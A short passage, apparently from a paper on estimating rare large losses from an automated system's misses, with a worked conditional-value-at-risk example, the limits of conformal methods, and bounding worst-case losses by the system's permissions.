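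The size of the losses can be as hard to estimate as their number. Suppose policy B handles 100,000 cases a month and one miss in 1,000 costs 1,000,000 instead of the usual 1,000. Such a loss occurs in about 2% of months but accounts for half of the expected loss from misses. Two years of records have a 62% chance of containing none. If they contain none, the organisation would estimate its conditional value at risk from misses (the average loss in the worst 5% of months) at about 30,000, when the true figure is about 430,000.

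Conformal methods don't fill this gap. Angelopoulos and colleagues can limit how often the loss exceeds a set amount, but they leave open whether their approach can control conditional value at risk. Limiting how often a loss exceeds 10,000 also treats losses of 20,000 and 1,000,000 alike. An organisation can estimate an upper bound on the largest loss before it happens by listing what the system has permission to delete, pay or publish and pricing the worst of those actions.
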